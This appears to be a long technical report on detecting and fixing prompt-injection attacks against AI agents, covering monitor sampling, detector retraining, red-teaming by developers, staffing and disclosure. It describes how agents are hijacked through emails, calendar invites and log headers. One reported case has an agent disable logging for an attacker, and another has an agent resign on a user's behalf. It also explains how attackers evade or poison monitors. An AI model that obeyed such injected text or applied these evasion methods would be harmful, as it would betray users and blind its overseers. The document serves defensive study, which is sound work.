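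Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean items. At a minute each, reading them would take 5,000 hours. Even then, the vendor would know only that it probably gets fewer than 20 attacks a day. The detector in the earlier example misses one attack a day, or 1 in 2 million items, and ruling out that rate would take 6 million clean items. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every attack. If they recognise half, they have to read twice as many items.

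Targeted sampling finds far more attacks for the same effort. Suppose that 20,000 of the day's items led the assistant to send something outside the company, change payment details or store a memory, and that 16 of the 20 attacks are among them. Reviewers who read 1,000 of these items at random each day find 0.8 attacks a day on average, compared with 0.01 a day, or one every 100 days, if they sample 1,000 items from all the traffic.

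The vendor can still estimate the total number of attacks, as long as reviewers choose at random within each group. If group $h$ has $N_h$ items, and the reviewers read $n_h$ of them and find $a_h$ attacks, the estimate is

$$\hat A=\sum_h N_h\frac{a_h}{n_h}$$

Finding one attack among 1,000 items sampled from the 20,000 risky ones would suggest that the whole group contains about 20 attacks, though an estimate based on a single find is very uncertain.

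The results depend mainly on which groups the vendor chooses. Since missed attacks can score as low as ordinary mail, the vendor should choose groups based on what the assistant did, what it could have done, and recent changes to its tools. The vendor can check that choice with a small random sample of everything else. At 200 items a day, this sample would find one of the four remaining attacks about once every seven years, so it is useful only if the vendor has badly misjudged where attacks arrive.

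### Attacks on the monitor

An attacker who knows about the monitor can try to stay within its limits. In the CUSUM example, an attacker who causes two extra blocked calls a day will probably go unnoticed for a long time, because two is below the allowance of three. If the vendor recalculates the normal average every month, the attacker can also raise that average gradually. Keeping an old baseline alongside the current one makes this harder.

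An agent's actions can look normal because the agent has permission to take them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical attacker who takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. The attack is detected late because the log attributes every action to a trusted agent.

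Attackers can also flood the monitor with false alarms. Suppose the vendor's staff can read 2,000 alarms a day, and an attacker sends 18,000 harmless emails written to trigger the detector. If the staff read alarms in random order, they will see about 2 of the day's 19 alarms from real attacks. Grouping near-identical alarms defeats a flood of similar emails, but an attacker can use a language model to make every email different. Ranking alarms by what the assistant did next works better, because an email that triggers the detector but doesn't change the assistant's actions stays near the bottom of the list.

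The most direct attack is to write instructions into the logs, which works only if a language model reads them. Adrien Merveille, Check Point's technical director for France, described such a case to the French technology site Clubic. A company had AI agents search its security logs for signs of attack. The attackers used a free-text header in a web request to tell the agent to stop logging traffic from a certain address for ten minutes. The agent did so, and the attack went unrecorded. The attackers then used a final hidden message to tell the agent to return to normal.

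The account is second-hand, and Clubic doesn't name the company, so it is hard to verify, though parts of it are plausible. The security firm Eye Security found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, wrote request headers into its logs without cleaning them, and that an outsider could insert nearly 15 KB of text this way (Kerkhofs, 2026, *Log poisoning in AI agents*). In Merveille's story, the agent could also turn logging off, which is less usual. If the agent could only read logs, it could overlook the attack or lie about it, but the record would survive.

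Experiments confirm that text in logs can mislead the models that read them. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted four kinds of instruction in synthetic security logs and had GPT-4o-mini analyse them. Direct orders to ignore the evidence never made the model label an attack benign, but text written as if by a security administrator did in 68% of cases. Telling the model that the log fields contained untrusted data lowered this rate to 15%.

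Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the end of a log entry, followed by a favourable verdict, distorted 96% of summaries with no defence and 38% when the model had to choose from fixed templates. The model usually left the attack out or played it down, and rarely called it benign, so a check for false labels would have missed nearly all of these cases. Across all the tasks and kinds of instruction, the best defence reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes attacks that never worked against any defence, so it understates the risk from more effective attacks.

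Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found much higher success rates on three commercial models, averaging 83.4% without special defences. Splitting an instruction across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time receives only fragments, still succeeded 76.4% of the time. With combined defences, the success rate was 8.4%. *LogJack* (2026) tested guardrails from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and an open-source classifier, as screens on the model's input. Instructions formatted as log entries got past all of them. The two sets of success rates come from different models and attacks, so neither predicts how a particular company's monitor would perform.

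A judge that screens emails has the same weakness. Biswas took about 210 malicious inputs and added a sentence telling the judge that the content was safe, which raised the judge's miss rate from 71% to 81%. But the same sentence made the attacks much easier for ordinary classifiers to detect. The miss rate fell from 56% to 4% for Prompt Guard 2 and from 68% to 19% for ProtectAI's detector. This is a good reason to run a classifier alongside a judge, at least until attackers find wording that evades both.

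The instruction in Merveille's story would have failed if ordinary code had written the log and the agent had lacked permission to change it. *Authorization Architectures* notes that the US standards institute NIST has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. Ordinary code can also count blocked calls, compare addresses and look for decoys without running any text through a language model. A model can help staff by summarising alarms, but it shouldn't be able to close them.

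## Updating the defence when a new attack is found

Suppose monitoring finds an email that the detector scored as safe but that made the assistant send a contract to an outside address. Similar emails may already be reaching other employees. How many succeed depends on the exposure window, the time between an attack's first use and the deployment of a defence that stops it.

If attackers make $n$ attempts a day, each with probability $p$ of success, the expected number of hijacks in a window of $w$ days is

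$$H=npw$$

With 20 attempts a day and a 30% success rate, the company can expect six hijacks a day, or 84 in a 14-day window and 18 in a three-day one. The window opens when attackers first use the attack, so if nobody notices it for ten days, about 60 hijacks will probably have happened before work on a fix begins.

A partial fix can help a lot if it comes early. If a temporary block on day 3 stops 80% of the successful attempts and the full fix arrives on day 14, the expected total is $6\times(3+0.2\times11)$, or about 31 hijacks. Delay does more harm if the attack is spreading. If attempts start at 20 a day and grow by 20% daily, the expected total is about 22 hijacks for a three-day window and about 355 for a 14-day one.

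### The update cycle

1. Confirm the attack. Staff replay the email on an isolated copy of the assistant, with the same user request and the same versions of the model and tools. They should do this several times, because an attack that works 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing in one replay, but only about a 3% chance of failing in all of ten.
2. Find its variants. Staff, or a language model working for them, change the wording, language, file format and goal, and keep the versions that still work on the copy. They set some of these aside for testing, and search the logs for earlier victims.
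3. Block it for now. The safest temporary block is usually on the action, since attackers can reword the email. The company could require approval for every outgoing message with a contract attached.
4. Build a lasting fix, by writing a rule, retraining the detector or retraining the agent's own model.
5. Test for regressions. The new version has to stop the variants that staff set aside and the old attacks that the previous version stopped. It also has to leave ordinary mail alone and complete ordinary tasks.
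6. Deploy in stages. In shadow mode, the new defence records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. It then goes live for a few users, with the old version ready in case something breaks.
7. Check the result. Staff watch what the new defence blocks, and attack it again with a search that adapts to it.

Careful testing delays the lasting fix. In the example above, a week in shadow mode would allow another 42 hijacks without the temporary block, so the block should stay on until the fix is live.

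### Choosing between a rule, a classifier and a new model

The table is a rough guide to the options in step 4.

| Fix | Time to build | What it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Minutes to hours | Text that matches the pattern, often only close copies | Upkeep, and false alarms if the pattern is broad |
| Classifier | Hours to days | Often other versions of the same technique | Labelled examples and a new check of the threshold |
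| Agent's own model | Weeks to months | Potentially the technique in any wording, if training generalises | Computing, and tests of everything else the model does |

Most companies can't retrain a commercial model themselves and have to wait for its developer to do it. Piet and colleagues say that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks, so they put a separate detector in front of the model.

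*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) is the best direct comparison of rules and classifiers. It proposed that developers measure how well a chatbot defence recovers after a few examples of a new jailbreak, instead of looking for a defence that resists every jailbreak. Each defence received as little as one successful example from each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model summarised the technique in the example and made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write variants for other harmful requests. The researchers then tested each defence on new attacks of the same kind, and on altered attacks that it had not trained on. For instance, they tested a defence trained on requests in a Caesar cipher against requests in Morse code.

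With one example per strategy, a fine-tuned classifier reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on the altered ones. Text-pattern rules written by a language model reduced success on the same kind of attack more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered attacks than the classifier did. Writing more variants helped the classifier far more than using a more capable model to write them.

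The classifier also caused the smallest increase in refusals of harmless requests. This result may make it look better than it is, because the harmless test requests came from WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training examples. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly have learned to recognise WildChat requests.

They also assume that someone can tell afterwards from the model's harmful answer that a jailbreak succeeded, but an email that the assistant sent may not show that an attack succeeded.

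### Letting a detector label its own training data

Retraining a classifier every week requires new labelled examples, and companies are unlikely to pay people to label 100,000 emails a month. One alternative is self-training, in which the detector labels the new data and then trains on those labels. JailbreaksOverTime, a study by Piet and colleagues, is the most detailed test of whether this works against changing attacks.

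Their data contain 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The benign prompts are real prompts from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers relabelled them by hand. To simulate the other 3,000, they drew ten jailbreaks for each day from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreaks. In half the draws, on average, they imitated a novice, who is more likely to pick a jailbreak with many votes. In the rest, they imitated an experienced user, who is more likely to pick one that is gaining votes quickly. They then gave almost every jailbreak its own harmful request.

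The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, as a detector, using the first month of data with correct labels. Each week, the current detector labelled that week's prompts, and the researchers trained a new detector on all the data so far. Without updates, the original detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. This self-training raised the detection rate to 99.7%, the same as retraining each week with correct labels for every prompt.

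Self-training can work only if the detector already recognises most examples of a new attack. Suppose it catches 90 of 100 new jailbreaks. The next version trains on the detector's own labels, 90 correct and 10 wrong, and will probably learn to catch some of the 10 that were missed. Next month's jailbreaks are then only slightly unfamiliar to it. Jailbreaks changed slowly enough in 2023 for this to work, and starting with a month of correct labels helped.

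The simulation may also have made the task easier. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use only 74 templates, an average of about 40 prompts each. Once the detector has learned a template, it will probably recognise it when it contains a different harmful request. An attacker who rewrites every email from scratch gives the detector less to learn from.

The table shows how self-training did under less favourable conditions. All figures are detection rates at an FPR of 1%.

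| Set-up | Never updated | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One month, only the most uncertain half of new data | 98.0% | 97.8% | not tested |
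| One month, smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month, only the final layer trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With one week of initial labels, self-training did slightly worse than no updating. It could no longer reach an FPR of 0.1%, and at 0.3% it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% for the detector that never changed. Differences of half a point mean little here, because most of these tests were run only once, and the never-updated detector's result was uncertain by about two points even over ten runs. The gap between training on the detector's own labels and training on correct ones is more convincing, since with correct labels the detector caught at least 99.7% of jailbreaks in every set-up where they were tried.

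The items a detector is least sure about are usually the most useful ones for people to label. If a team tries to save money by having the detector label them instead, these are also the items it is most likely to label wrongly.

A sudden change in attacks is worse still. Piet and colleagues also tested their self-trained detector on 1,200 prompts from GCG, the gradient attack described earlier, which adds odd-looking strings of tokens to a request. The detector caught about 12% of them. If these prompts had arrived in a normal week, it would have labelled roughly 1,056 of them as benign and 144 as attacks in its next training set. The researchers didn't retrain the detector on these prompts, but training on those labels could easily have taught it to ignore the attack.

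### Testing a suspected attack by its effects

Their second method, active monitoring, needs no training data about jailbreaks. It tests whether a prompt makes a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, which any jailbreak has to do.

The monitor checks whether the chatbot's answer to the prompt was harmful, and ignores the prompt if it wasn't. If it was, a language model separates the harmful request from the surrounding text. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into that surrounding text one at a time, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends each new prompt to a small model. If the small model's answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor labels the surrounding text a jailbreak.

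Counting types of harm keeps the monitor from misclassifying a long story written to get one harmful answer as a reusable jailbreak. The story may produce that same answer whatever request the monitor inserts, in which case all ten answers would be harmful but would contain only one type of harm.

On the 2023 data, active monitoring did worse than the self-trained detector, catching 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, at an FPR of 1%. But it did much better than the detector on two automated attacks that were absent from those data. The table shows the share that each method caught. AutoDAN, like GCG, searches for jailbreaks automatically.

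| Attack | Effective attacks, by effects | Effective attacks, self-trained detector | All attempts, by effects | All attempts, self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 79% | 14% | 59% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% | 40% | 9% |

Most of the remaining misses happened because the language model couldn't separate the request from nonsensical text around it.

The two methods work well together. In the 2023 data, 57% of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed had produced a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught three-quarters of those. Active monitoring's false positive rate of 1% is too high to add what it flags to the training data automatically, so the researchers suggest sending it to an analyst.

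An email assistant would need a different version of the test, because sending a contract isn't harmful in itself. Staff could test the assistant on a suspicious email several times, pairing it in each run with a different, unrelated user request that doesn't call for sending anything. If the assistant tries to send files to the same outside address in every run, the instruction almost certainly came from the email. This test would miss an injection that works only with one kind of request, such as a false account number in an invoice.

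None of these figures transfers directly to agents. The study covers single messages sent to chatbots. Its jailbreaks are reusable and were mostly written by people in 2023, and its attackers don't know about the detector. Someone who sends the assistant a new version after every failure may change the attack far more in a week than JailbreakChat's users did in a month.

### Rules that a language model writes

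CAITLYN, a system by Liang and colleagues, is designed to automate step 4 for agents. When an attack gets through, a language model proposes a detection rule. A separate program then tests whether the rule matches every example of the attack and flags no more than one of five benign samples. If the rule fails, the model receives the reasons and proposes another rule, for up to five rounds. A second model reviews the proposals, and a final filter removes rules that are too broad.

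That filter is essential because five benign samples are very few. If the samples are typical, a rule that flags 10% of ordinary mail has about a 92% chance of flagging at most one of them. When CAITLYN has signs that something went wrong but no example of the attack text, it also keeps a new rule in shadow mode. The rule can start blocking after 50 scans without a false alarm, provided it has caught at least one attack. A rule that flags 2% of benign items still has a 36% chance of raising no false alarm in 50 benign scans.

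Liang and colleagues tested CAITLYN on 200 new attacks, most of which contain no obvious command. In one, a file lists a real security contact but gives the attacker's address in a later status field. Fixed defences, including CAITLYN's original rules, let 72.5% to 80.0% of these attacks succeed on three agents. After CAITLYN learned from the attacks it missed, the rate fell by about 40 percentage points, to 38.5% on one agent and 39.5% on the other two.

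This doesn't show that CAITLYN can stop unfamiliar attacks. The 200 test cases include the 100 used to update it, and the other 100 come from the same nine families. The table gives the number of successful attacks on one agent, OpenClaw, calculated from the paper's percentages for each family.

| Attack families | Cases | Successes before update | Successes after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status field, policy delta, search mirror | 75 | 73 | 0 |
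| Freshness framing, latest event, directory alias, ledger update | 85 | 81 | 77 |
| Mail follow-up, operational command | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the improvement came from three attack families, which the new rules stopped completely. Attacks from the next four families succeeded about as often as before, and those from the last two had never worked, even with no defence. The four rules that survived the filter match a single line of a certain length that contains a command to download a program and run it immediately. The researchers say attackers can easily get round these rules by rewriting the attack.

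They also ran a cleaner test, in which CAITLYN learned from half the cases in each family, one family at a time, then tried to detect the other half. Detection rose from 16 to 30 of the 100 held-out cases, with no increase in false alarms. Four of the 14 extra detections were ledger updates, and the other ten were mail follow-ups, the kind that hadn't fooled any agent. So even within families it had just trained on, CAITLYN learned to catch very few new attacks that would have done harm. Neither test measures how well it detects attacks from a family it wasn't trained on.

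The order of updates also mattered. When CAITLYN received all the missed attacks at once, they were too varied for it to find a rule that matched them, so it added none. A company using a system like this should group similar attacks before generating a rule.

Even so, automation can shorten the time a system is exposed to a new attack. In a further experiment, an attacker who could read the new rules had five tries at rewriting each of 113 blocked attacks, and got 38 past the detector. One more update caught all 38, but CAITLYN had used those same attacks to write the new rule. The false alarm rate also rose from 0.4% to 2.0% after this single round of rewriting. With about 100,000 benign emails a month, that means 2,000 false alarms instead of 400.

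In the main experiment, CAITLYN made 77 runs to write rules, and 59 of them produced nothing that passed. The other 18 produced 24 rules, of which the filter removed 20. At the default limit of ten runs a day, 77 runs would take about eight days, so a company has reason to keep its temporary block in place after the system starts work.

### How developers attack and retrain their own agents

Agent developers can look for new attacks themselves instead of waiting for an attacker to use one. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The model then revises the draft and tries again.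 OpenAI hopes that access to the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders lack, will help it find attacks before they do.

In one attack that the model found, an email in the user's inbox told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like these and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and limits outside the model. OpenAI adds techniques used by real attackers to the same process.

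If OpenAI fixes an attack before anyone else discovers it, the exposure window is zero. But its post doesn't report repair times or attack success rates before and after the update. It also can't show whether outsiders would have found the same attacks. OpenAI doesn't expect this approach to solve prompt injection. It says that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). GPT-Red, described earlier, is a later example of the same approach.

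Google DeepMind has published much more about its results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team prepared training data for Gemini 2.5. They wrote varied conversations in which an agent used tools and handled private information, then used automated attacks to generate thousands of successful injections. To get an example of the right behaviour for each injection, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They then trained the model to respond the same way without the warning.

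To find out what this achieved, the researchers first replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then searched for new attacks against Gemini 2.5 using TAP and Actor-Critic, which write attacks in ordinary language, and Beam Search, which adds a string of nearly random tokens. In each scenario, the attacker tried to steal a passport number through one of the agent's tools.

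| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell by about 47 percentage points, but TAP still succeeded almost every time against the calendar tool, which the researchers had left out of the training data. They say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the new searches.

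The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. The researchers suspect that the added capability made attacks in ordinary language more effective, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better.

Adding a second defence helped more than the training alone. A warning placed after the untrusted text, telling Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private information, cut TAP's success rate against the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which did not have the special training. So most of the protection in this scenario seems to have come from the warning, a sentence or so in the prompt that a developer can change in minutes. But the warning would also get in the way when a user wants the assistant to send private information to someone they trust.

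Shi, Lin and colleagues report that training against attacks doesn't have to make a model worse at ordinary work. They saw no noticeable loss in Gemini 2.5, which matched other leading models on a public ranking based on users' preferences. This is encouraging, since He and colleagues measured large losses in small models, but a general ranking is weak evidence that an agent still handles a supplier's email correctly.

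### Poisoned updates and forgotten attacks

A defence that learns from incoming mail gives attackers another way to influence it. Someone could send the assistant fake attacks that all contain a phrase from a competitor's invoices. A rule or classifier based on these emails may then block the competitor's real invoices. To get past a self-trained detector, an attacker could send harmless emails that become slightly more like an attack each week. The detector labels each batch as benign and trains on it, so it gradually learns to accept the wording of the real attack.

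Piet and colleagues saw no such damage, but they assumed that nobody was trying to cause it. A company that expects attackers to try should limit how much of the training data can come from one sender, and should record where each example came from so it can remove bad ones later. It also needs a human-labelled test set that no automatic process can change, and it shouldn't deploy a new detector that does worse on that set than the old one.

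Liang and colleagues built several protections into CAITLYN. The model that writes the rules gets a summary of the new attack's features, such as length and keywords, instead of the attack itself, which might contain instructions for the model. It also gets similar attacks from the existing collection, so this barrier isn't complete. Sharing examples between companies is off by default, and a person has to approve any shared rule before other companies receive it. The researchers haven't tested these protections against a full poisoning campaign and exclude attackers who have taken over an operator's account.

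CAITLYN's limit of ten runs a day stops an attacker from running up a large bill, but an attacker could use up those runs with worthless attacks and send the real one later that day. A company could reduce this risk by reserving some runs for attacks that staff have confirmed.

Updating a defence can also make it worse at detecting older attacks. If a company trains its classifier only on this month's attacks, the weights it used to detect last year's may change, and attackers who reuse those will get through again. Piet and colleagues avoided this by retraining on all the data so far, but the training set then grows every week, and they tested this for only ten months. It takes less computation to keep a fixed number of examples of every known technique, however rare it has become, and include them in each round of training.

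Adding a rule doesn't overwrite the others, and in CAITLYN's family-by-family test, detection of earlier families never fell. But the system keeps at most 256 active rules and gradually retires those that go unused. An attacker who saved an old attack for a year might find that the rule against it had been retired. The company should keep the attack in its regression tests after retiring the rule, so that staff know which old attacks would work again.

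## People, data and legal duties that monitoring requires

A company can't update its defence against an attack it has no record of, and usually no single organisation has the whole record. Suppose text in a supplier's email leads the company's AI assistant to put a contract in a shared folder that an outsider can read. The table shows what each party would know about the attack.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
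|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts and outputs that pass through its service, from many customers | Whether the user wanted the action, and what happened afterwards |
| Company that deploys the agent | The email, the request, the tool calls, detector scores and approvals | Attacks on other companies; changes inside the model or an outside tool |
| Tool supplier | Calls to its own service, and who changed a file or tool description | The user's request, and the email that led to the call |
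| User | What they meant, and whether the result was right | The hidden instruction |

The file-sharing supplier would see a valid login and an ordinary change of permissions. The user could say that nobody asked for the change, but may never learn that it happened.

Where a company monitors also affects what it can see. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes how Rein Security, a vendor, attacked an unnamed retailer's assistant, starting with a product comparison feature that fetched outside web pages. Rein argues that a gateway, a filter that inspects prompts going into a model and responses coming out, can't observe tool calls or retrieved content. That is true if the gateway checks only what the customer types and the assistant's final answer. A gateway that checks every call to the model would also receive the retrieved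 pages, because the agent's program adds them to the prompt.

### Sharing the record, and what restricts it

To recognise a new attack, the parties need to combine the passage that carried the instruction, where it entered, what the user had asked for, which tool call followed and whether it worked. They also need the versions of the model and tools, and either a session identifier or accurate times to match one party's log with another's, but rarely the rest of the mailbox.

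The company can replace names and account numbers with placeholders before it shares the passage, but it should check that the attack still works afterwards. A false invoice, for example, depends on its account number, which may also be the most useful detail to share.

Emails contain personal data about people who never chose to use the assistant, so data-protection law limits how long a company may keep the emails and who may read them. Deleting emails early protects those people but also destroys evidence. If an attacker plants a false memory in March and the assistant acts on it in May, a log that goes back 30 days won't show where the memory came from. The company could delete most mail on the usual schedule and keep records of memory entries for longer, each with the passage it came from.

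Customer contracts can be stricter than the law. A vendor that runs the assistant for many companies can spot the same passage in 40 mailboxes, but its contracts may forbid staff from reading mail, or forbid using one customer's mail to train a detector that protects the others. The vendor should ask customers in advance for narrow permission to have staff read flagged items, keep confirmed attacks and share them with personal details removed.

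A company should also get promises from its tool suppliers, especially those that run tools on their own servers. Infosecurity Magazine lists three questions from Ox Security: who controls the tool, whether anyone can verify the code it runs, and whether the company will know when that code changes. A contract can require notice of changes and access to logs after an attack, but a dishonest supplier could still break those terms.

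### What it costs to read the alarms

The vendor in the monitoring example gets 2,019 alarms a day, 19 of them real. Let $A$ be the number of attacks, $B$ the number of benign items, $d$ the share of attacks the detector catches, $f$ its FPR and $m$ the minutes an analyst spends on each alarm. The work takes

$$\frac{m}{60}(dA+fB)$$

hours a day. At three minutes an alarm, that is 101 hours. Analysts who each read alarms for six hours a shift would need 17 people on duty every day, and about 24 on the payroll to cover weekends, before anyone takes a holiday. At a tenth of the FPR, with detection unchanged, the vendor would have 219 alarms and 11 hours of work, enough for two analysts.

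A vendor can't usually get that result by raising the detector's threshold, because that also makes it miss more attacks. The table compares some options at three minutes per alarm. The second row assumes that the higher threshold lowers detection from 95% to 70%. The judge is the general-purpose model described earlier, which catches 57% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. The last row assumes, as before, that 20,000 items a day lead to a risky action, such as sending something outside the company, and that these include 16 of the 20 attacks.

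| Which alarms analysts read | Alarms a day | Hours a day | Attacks found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2,019 | 101 | 19 |
| All, after raising the threshold to a tenth of the FPR | 214 | 11 | 14 |
| Those a judge model also flags | 31 | 1.6 | 11 |
| Those, plus 200 random ones the judge dismissed | 231 | 12 | 12 |
| Those followed by a risky action | 35 | 1.8 | 15 |

Raising the threshold saves the vendor about 90 hours of work a day but misses five more attacks, which is 18 hours saved for each additional attack missed. That may well be a good trade if the limits on tools stop most of these attacks from causing harm.

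The apparent efficiency of the last row depends on the detector's false alarms being no more common among risky actions than elsewhere. That option also misses attacks that only corrupt a summary. Reading 200 of the alarms the judge dismissed takes ten hours and finds less than one extra attack a day, but without this check the vendor won't know how many attacks the judge is missing.

All these figures depend on analysts recognising every real attack they see, an optimistic assumption when fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The vendor can test it by adding a few known attacks to the queue and counting how many the analysts catch.

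The three minutes also cover only the decision to dismiss an alarm or pass it on. If each real attack then takes two hours to investigate, 19 attacks a day add 38 hours of work, and reducing false alarms would not save any of that time.

Someone also has to read alarms at night and on weekends. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people working 35 hours each. If nobody reads alarms between six on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning, an attack can run for 63 hours, which means about 16 hijacks at the rate of six a day in the exposure-window example. A small company will probably do better to pay for a shared monitoring service, or to turn off the riskiest tools when nobody is watching.

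### When to test again

A routine software update can be as good a reason to repeat an adaptive test as a new tool or model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) reports on five flaws that Novee Security found in coding agents, three in Anthropic's Claude Code and one each in Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. All were in the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls and checks its permissions. In Codex, a mistake in the conditions for marking files as read-only let an attacker rewrite the file of standing instructions and so affect everything the agent did. The vendors fixed the flaws before Novee published them.

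The article repeats advice to recheck an agent whenever its software, dependencies or default settings change. For most of these updates, automatically replaying known attacks is enough. The table lists changes that justify a full adaptive test, with a safe setting to use while the test runs.

| Change | Who should report it | Until the test is finished |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | Engineers | Stay on the old version, if the developer still offers it |
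| A connector gains a tool that sends, writes or deletes | Whoever manages connectors | Keep the new tool off |
| The assistant gets wider permissions or needs fewer approvals | The administrator making the change | Keep the old setting |
| An update changes how the harness checks permissions | Engineers | Install it on a test copy first, unless it fixes a flaw attackers are using |
| A credible report describes a new technique | Security staff | Require approval for the actions the technique needs |

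### Who can switch the agent off

Someone needs the authority to restrict the assistant at any hour without calling a meeting. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, evidence of oversight should include a named reviewer, their authority to decide, what should make them intervene, whom they escalate to, and a record of what happened. An organisational chart does not count as evidence of oversight.

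Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants named people to be responsible for an agent's operation and able to halt it immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, which let staff stop one compromised agent without locking out the rest.

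Switching everything off also stops legitimate work, so people will hesitate. It helps to have smaller steps ready, such as requiring approval for outgoing mail, removing the sending tool, or letting the assistant read only mail from colleagues. The analyst on duty could be allowed to take any of these steps alone, with a second person required to turn a tool back on. Staff should rehearse both the smaller steps and the full shutdown, because untested controls may not work.

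### Telling whether the programme works

Four measures cover most of what a manager needs to know, and each can mislead.

**Time to notice** is the time from an attack's first use to its discovery. The average excludes attacks that nobody has discovered, so better monitoring can make it worse by finding old ones. The log's retention period also limits how far back anyone can trace the first use.

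**Time to fix** is the time from discovery to a working defence. The company should record separate times for the temporary block and the lasting fix, because a quick block could otherwise hide a lasting fix that takes months.

**Misses found by outsiders** can help estimate how many attacks nobody has found. Suppose the company's own monitoring found 30 distinct attacks in a year and outsiders reported 12, of which the company already knew 8. If the outsiders' 12 are a random sample of all the attacks, the monitoring finds about two-thirds of them, and the total is about

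$$\frac{30\times12}{8}=45$$

Together the two groups found 34 attacks, so about 11 remain unknown. Wildlife biologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate is rough because it is based on only eight attacks that both groups found. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the easy ones.

**The share of benign tasks blocked** can be much higher than the false positive rate (FPR). If a detector blocks 0.1% of benign items and a typical task involves 20 of them, it interrupts $1-0.999^{20}$, or about 2%, of tasks. Users who find the assistant unreliable may switch off its protections, and a log of alarms won't record that.

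### Reporting and sharing new attacks

A researcher who finds an attack on a product normally tells the vendor first and publishes once there is a fix. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes one such case. Researchers at Miggo Security hid an instruction in a calendar invitation. When the user asked an innocent question about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new event, which the attacker could read under the settings many companies use. Google fixed the problem after Miggo reported it.

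Bug bounties pay outsiders to report attacks, and they also let the company count how many attacks outsiders find. A bounty for prompt injections needs some unusual rules on whether an attack that works once in 20 attempts counts, and whether a known technique in new wording earns a second payment. The company should also provide a test mailbox with fake contracts, so that nobody has to attack real mailboxes.

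The vendor may not agree that anything needs fixing. The Hacker News article also describes a way to gain extra privileges in Google's Vertex AI platform, and Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

The standard public record of a software flaw is an entry in the CVE catalogue, which identifies the affected product and versions. An administrator can look up the entry, compare version numbers and install the update. This works for a flaw like EchoLeak, which Microsoft could fix in one place, and for mistakes in a harness, such as one of the Claude Code flaws (CVE-2026-54316) and the Gemini CLI flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

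A catalogue organised by product is much less suited to a technique that works on many models. Constantin traces the four attacks of July 2026 to a single shared flaw, but such a catalogue would record it separately for each product, or not at all. Each entry also lists a version as either affected or fixed, while retraining a model may only lower an attack's success rate, as it did with Gemini 2.5. The technique's severity also depends on the agent's tools, so no single score would be right for every company.

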